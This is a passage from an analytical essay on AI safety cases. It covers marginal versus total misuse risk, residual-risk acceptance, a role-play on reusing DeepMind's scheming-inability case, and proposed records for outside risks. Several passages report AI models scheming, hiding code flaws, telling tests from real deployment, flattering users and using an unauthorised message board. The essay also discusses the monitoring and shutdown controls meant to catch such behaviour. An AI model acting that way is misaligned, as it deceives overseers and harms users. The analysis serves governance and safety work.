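- Nobody outside the company is both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. A thief who copied the model's weights could remove them all.

The evidence for several of these is "expert assessment". That may be unavoidable, but an expert who approves false figures adds little to a safety case, so a developer could at least check how carefully its experts work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one such check, in which a cybersecurity expert was asked to review 12 probabilities, three of which had been deliberately falsified along with the reasons given for them.

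Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, and recommend choosing values that overstate the risk. They also warn that a developer that overdoes this will keep "crying wolf". Overstating the risk can compensate for an error in a number, such as how long novices persist, but not for an error in the model's structure. For example, the case assumes that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route. If the assistant also helps skilled criminals, the case will miss that risk, however cautious its estimates about novices are.

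Some claims about the developer itself are also weaker than they look. The evidence that it will fix a problem within a month is its own policy, but at OpenAI, agents were still using an unauthorised message board a month after staff first noticed one. Another claim is that the safeguards will stay in place, yet Anthropic's biological weapons filters had a gap that lasted 11 months. A third claim, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, rests partly on the assumption that models are too poor at deception to avoid detection in safety testing. That was reasonable in 2025, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment.

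The safety case covers only an assistant that the developer hosts. If a deployer builds the model into its own app, the developer may check the deployer's identity but not the identities of the app's users. Clymer and colleagues also leave out the argument that a model is safe on balance because it helps society defend itself, although their formula could include it. Better defences would lower D, the damage from each success, or p(t), the chance of success, and the developer could calculate the resulting reduction in risk.

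### What a rival's release does to the argument

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year at a large cyberattack, and each success does $100 million of damage. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Success rate | Successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1 | $100 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.5% | 5 | $500 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.15% | 1.5 | $150 million |
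| Assistant with safeguards, plus a rival's open-weight model | 0.4% | 4 | $400 million |

At first, the guarded assistant adds half a successful attack a year, or $50 million of risk. If the developer's threshold for added risk is $60 million, the assistant passes. If the government will tolerate a total of $200 million a year from attacks of this kind, the assistant passes that test too, because the total is $150 million.

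Then a rival publishes an open-weight model that raises the success rate to 0.4% for everyone. Novices no longer need the guarded assistant, so its marginal risk falls to about zero and it passes the first test more easily. Although the developer's assistant hasn't changed, total expected damage has risen to $400 million, twice what the government would tolerate.

In their top claim, Clymer and colleagues say both that the assistant does not "pose" risk above the threshold and that it does not "increase" risk above it. Their calculation supports only the second version, because it subtracts the risk that would exist anyway. Someone who read only the first version might think the claim covered total risk.

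A marginal test also makes the safeguards look less valuable. Before the rival's release, removing them would have added 3.5 successes a year, or $350 million. After it, removing them would add one, or $100 million. With a threshold of $60 million, the developer could weaken its safeguards until 0.46% of attempts succeeded, three times the original rate, and still pass. Company policies that allow weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release rely on the same reasoning.

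The assistant's added risk depends on the baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft compares its models with the tools already available, including current open-weight models, so it would use the 0.4%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already on the market. A fixed baseline from before modern AI would keep the assistant's added risk at $50 million instead of letting it vanish. But somebody would still have to add up the effects of all the models to get the $400 million, because comparing one assistant with a baseline, old or new, doesn't produce that figure.

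European transport regulators use a rule that resembles a marginal test. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing one. This works well for trains because a new train usually replaces an old one, but a new AI model often adds to those already in use, and an open-weight model stays available permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore argues that a developer must not justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

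A developer's marginal risk can also be much smaller than the total risk divided by the number of developers. Under the post *marginal risk is bs* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

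Marginal risk is still useful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Marginal risk also correctly shows the developer in the example that withdrawing its assistant would prevent almost no attacks. This holds only if attackers gain nothing by combining the two models, which a red team with access to both could test. The total is useful for showing governments and likely victims that they need better defences. If those defences halved the damage from each successful attack, they would save $200 million a year.

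A safety case could therefore contain both figures. The developer would have to prove the marginal claim before release and report the total to someone with the power to act on it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes something close to this, in which a company that crossed a threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, and the regulator might be able to veto the decision. The developer could only estimate the total roughly, because it knows little about its rivals' users, but even a rough estimate would show that the situation had changed.

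### The whole life of the system

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI mostly start too late. The drafts they reviewed tend to start with a finished model and treat it as safe to deploy if the developer can't find anything wrong with it. Makers of aircraft engines test what happens when a bird hits one, but that test is one step in an argument that begins with the design. An equivalent case for AI would start with what the developer put into the training data and whether it chose a design whose reasoning people can follow. It would continue after release until the developer retires the model.

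The objection is only partly fair to the misuse case, which follows the assistant closely after release, but it is right about the period before release. Clymer and colleagues discuss filtering dangerous material out of the training data only in an appendix, and the developer in their case never has to explain why it built a model with the dangerous ability. This omission affects which risks count as beyond the developer's control. If filtering could have removed the ability, the developer would have had much less need to estimate how many novices exist or how soon they give up.

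Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model fairly robustly, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Where filtering fails, the developer could still explain in the safety case what it tried at each stage and why it stopped. Readers could then tell risks that nobody knows how to design out from those the developer chose to leave in.

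Some critics doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers developed them for mature technologies, and that they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A developer with a polished safety case may also feel safer than it is, as the Nimrod's operators did. These doubts are strongest for outside risks, because the developer knows least about them. The safest response is to claim less. For example, a case limited to novices using a hosted assistant can be sound if it states that limit plainly.

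### Accepting a risk that other people bear

Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers document everything they have done about each residual risk. A hazard log lists the hazards and can be linked to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each one.

Their example is a model that might help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The training data contains relevant information and is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then accept the increase in sycophancy that comes with training on human feedback.

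The example works well as a record of what the developer did, but it has two problems as an account of acceptance. The first is that the training lowers one risk and raises another, and different people bear them. Everyone gains some protection from weapons, while the added risk falls mainly on users who are prone to delusions and on the people around them. A user who knows that a chatbot flatters can decide to use it anyway, but Suzanne Adams, whose estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her, had no such choice. An entry marked only "accepted" would hide that the developer had made a trade between two groups.

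The second problem is that the developer may not have finished reducing the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT within days, so developers have at least some control over how much their models flatter users. Feakins and colleagues themselves endorse the British ALARP rule, which would require the developer to show why less flattery wasn't practicable before anyone accepted the remaining risk.

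Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and the developer knows the most about it. But the developer could record in the log who bears the risk, what they have been told, and who spoke for them. A regulator could speak for bystanders, much as a users' representative speaks for users in the American military's procedure.

The same question arises for a much larger risk, scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that a training method could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remainder may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. If a scheming model could do serious damage outside the company, the developer's acceptance alone is not enough.

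### A robot maker tries to use someone else's safety case

Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could build on a developer's safety case. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The team had to find out whether the agent might scheme, for example by hiding a flaw in the code.

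Google DeepMind had already argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Its reasoning was that the model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one. The team hoped to use this safety case the way RobotCorp would use the documents supplied with a sensor it had bought, but could not for three reasons.

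First, the case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight of its staff and systems, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Second, the case concerned only "severe harm", which it didn't define and outside reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. An agent could do $500 million of damage to RobotCorp's customers without contradicting Google's claim. Third, both DeepMind and the outside reviewers had raised doubts about the argument, and nobody had resolved them.

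The outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), took six people about a day a week for three months. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered human misuse or honest mistakes. The reviewers found examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. An AI agent with permission to change important software could cause similar damage by accident.

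RobotCorp's team therefore designed its own safeguards. It limited the agent to product development, added code monitoring, and planned ways to shut down affected robots. Its safety claim was valid for three months, and any new version of the model could not add code until the company had checked it again. The team still listed 18 doubts about the case, most of them unresolved. One was that nobody had justified the target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm. In the end, the team changed its decision from deploying the agent to investing in better controls and evidence.

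The trial was a role-play by a small team, with no real robots and no evidence on whether the new controls would work. DeepMind's case may also have been a research exercise that was never meant for customers, and the outside reviewers couldn't establish whether it had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how dangerous such an agent would be. But the documents clearly show a mismatch between the two companies' needs, which a real customer would also face.

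Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply component safety cases, like those that accompany parts for railways and cars. These would set out the conditions of use and the requirements customers must meet. They would also describe how the model can fail and how someone could attack it, so that customers don't have to discover this themselves. Test results for a particular version of the model would help customers judge how capable an adversary their controls must withstand.

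The last requirement may be the hardest to meet, because developers replace their models often. A customer whose safety claim depends on one version needs warning of a change and enough time to test the new version before the developer withdraws the old one. A developer could promise this to hospitals and robot makers without promising it to every customer.

Component cases would also leave the customer with a difficult job. Barrett and colleagues expect that, after the attack on Hugging Face, developers will probably no longer be able to argue that their most capable models are unable to scheme. A developer could instead argue that its model is aligned and wouldn't cause harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues know of no such case. The customer would then have to control a component that might work against it, which is much harder than allowing for a sensor that sometimes fails.

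### A record for each outside risk

A developer could attach a short record to its safety case for every important assumption about people outside the company. The record would state the assumption, name an owner for each duty, and include proof that the owner has agreed and has the power to act. It would also describe a warning sign that the assumption is failing and the response if it fails.

Most of these entries have precedents. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues lists assumptions and requires a new safety case once the model has improved beyond them. Railway suppliers pass on conditions of use, and armed forces name who accepts a risk and who can ground an aircraft. The misuse case has a warning sign (the forecast) and a response. The new parts of the proposal are combining these in one record, demanding proof from owners outside the company, and keeping an entry for a risk that nobody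 will own. No developer or regulator has tried the whole record.

Both examples below are invented. The first continues the cyberattack example, and the second is about a hospital tool that gets one drug dose in 500 wrong.

| Entry | Misuse by novices | A hospital's prescription tool | Fewer junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | With all available models, at most 0.2% of attempts succeed | A pharmacist checks every prescription the tool drafts | Young people who miss out on junior office jobs find similar work |
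| Owners | Reducing: the developer, for its own assistant. Watching: a government testing institute. Accepting the total: the government. Paying: attackers, otherwise victims | Reducing, watching and accepting: the hospital, within medical rules. Paying: the hospital, or the developer if the model is worse than documented | Watching: the statistics agency. Reducing and accepting: nobody. Paying: young workers and taxpayers |
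| Proof of agreement and power | The institute has agreed to test major open-weight models within two weeks. A minister has accepted the limit and can fund defences | The hospital has signed the condition and employs enough pharmacists. The chief pharmacist can switch the tool off | The agency publishes the figures but cannot change hiring. No other owner has agreed |
| Warning sign | A free model answers half of the developer's harmful test requests | Pharmacists miss more than one in ten errors planted as a test | Youth employment in exposed jobs falls 10% below that of peers |
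| Response | The developer keeps its safeguards and reports the new total within a month. The government warns likely targets | The hospital stops using the tool until checks improve. The developer can cut off access | The developer publishes which occupations use its model, tells the government, and does not call the risk controlled |

In the misuse example, the limit of 0.2% corresponds to the $200 million a year that the government would tolerate. The rival's open-weight model raises the rate to 0.4%, so the assumption fails even though the assistant still passes its marginal test. The developer must then tell the government, as the record requires. The government has no way to withdraw the rival's model and can only protect likely targets and try to catch attackers, so the record should specify in advance who would pay for that protection.

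The hospital example shows why a signature isn't enough. If the tool drafts 10,000 prescriptions a month and each takes one minute to check properly, checking takes about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. A hospital that signs the condition without paying for those hours has put its pharmacists in the moral crumple zone. If one draft in 500 contains an error, the pharmacists should find about 20 errors a month. If they find only five, the model may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped checking properly. The hospital can find out which by planting known errors and removing any that the pharmacists miss before a patient gets the drug.

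A developer with thousands of customers can't negotiate a record with each of them. It could require a signed record only where a predictable failure could kill someone or do severe damage, and refuse that use to customers who won't sign. Ordinary terms of use are enough for a company that writes practice questions for pharmacy students. The developer of an open-weight model can't refuse anyone, so it should assume in its safety case that some deployers will leave out the check.

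Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have no standard way to record who is responsible for what at the points where their systems connect. A shared format would help, but companies could fill it in mechanically. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise their responses before release. These drills could include outsiders. For example, the developer could send the testing institute a mock alert about a dangerous open-weight model and check whether the right minister hears about it within a month.

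In the jobs example, two of the four duties have no willing owner. The warning sign may already have appeared in the United States, but the Canadian findings leave doubt about whether AI is responsible, so a sensible first response would be to investigate the cause. Incident reports won't help much because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, harm that builds up gradually across a society is hard to capture in them.

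Stopping every release until someone accepted this risk would block almost all new models, including ones that add little to it. A more limited rule could let the developer release a model with a blank entry if it had dealt with the other risks. The developer couldn't describe the overall risk as acceptable, or count retraining programmes as a safeguard when no government has promised them. It would also have to publish the blank entry and send it to the government. The government might still do nothing, but it could no longer assume that the developer was handling the problem.
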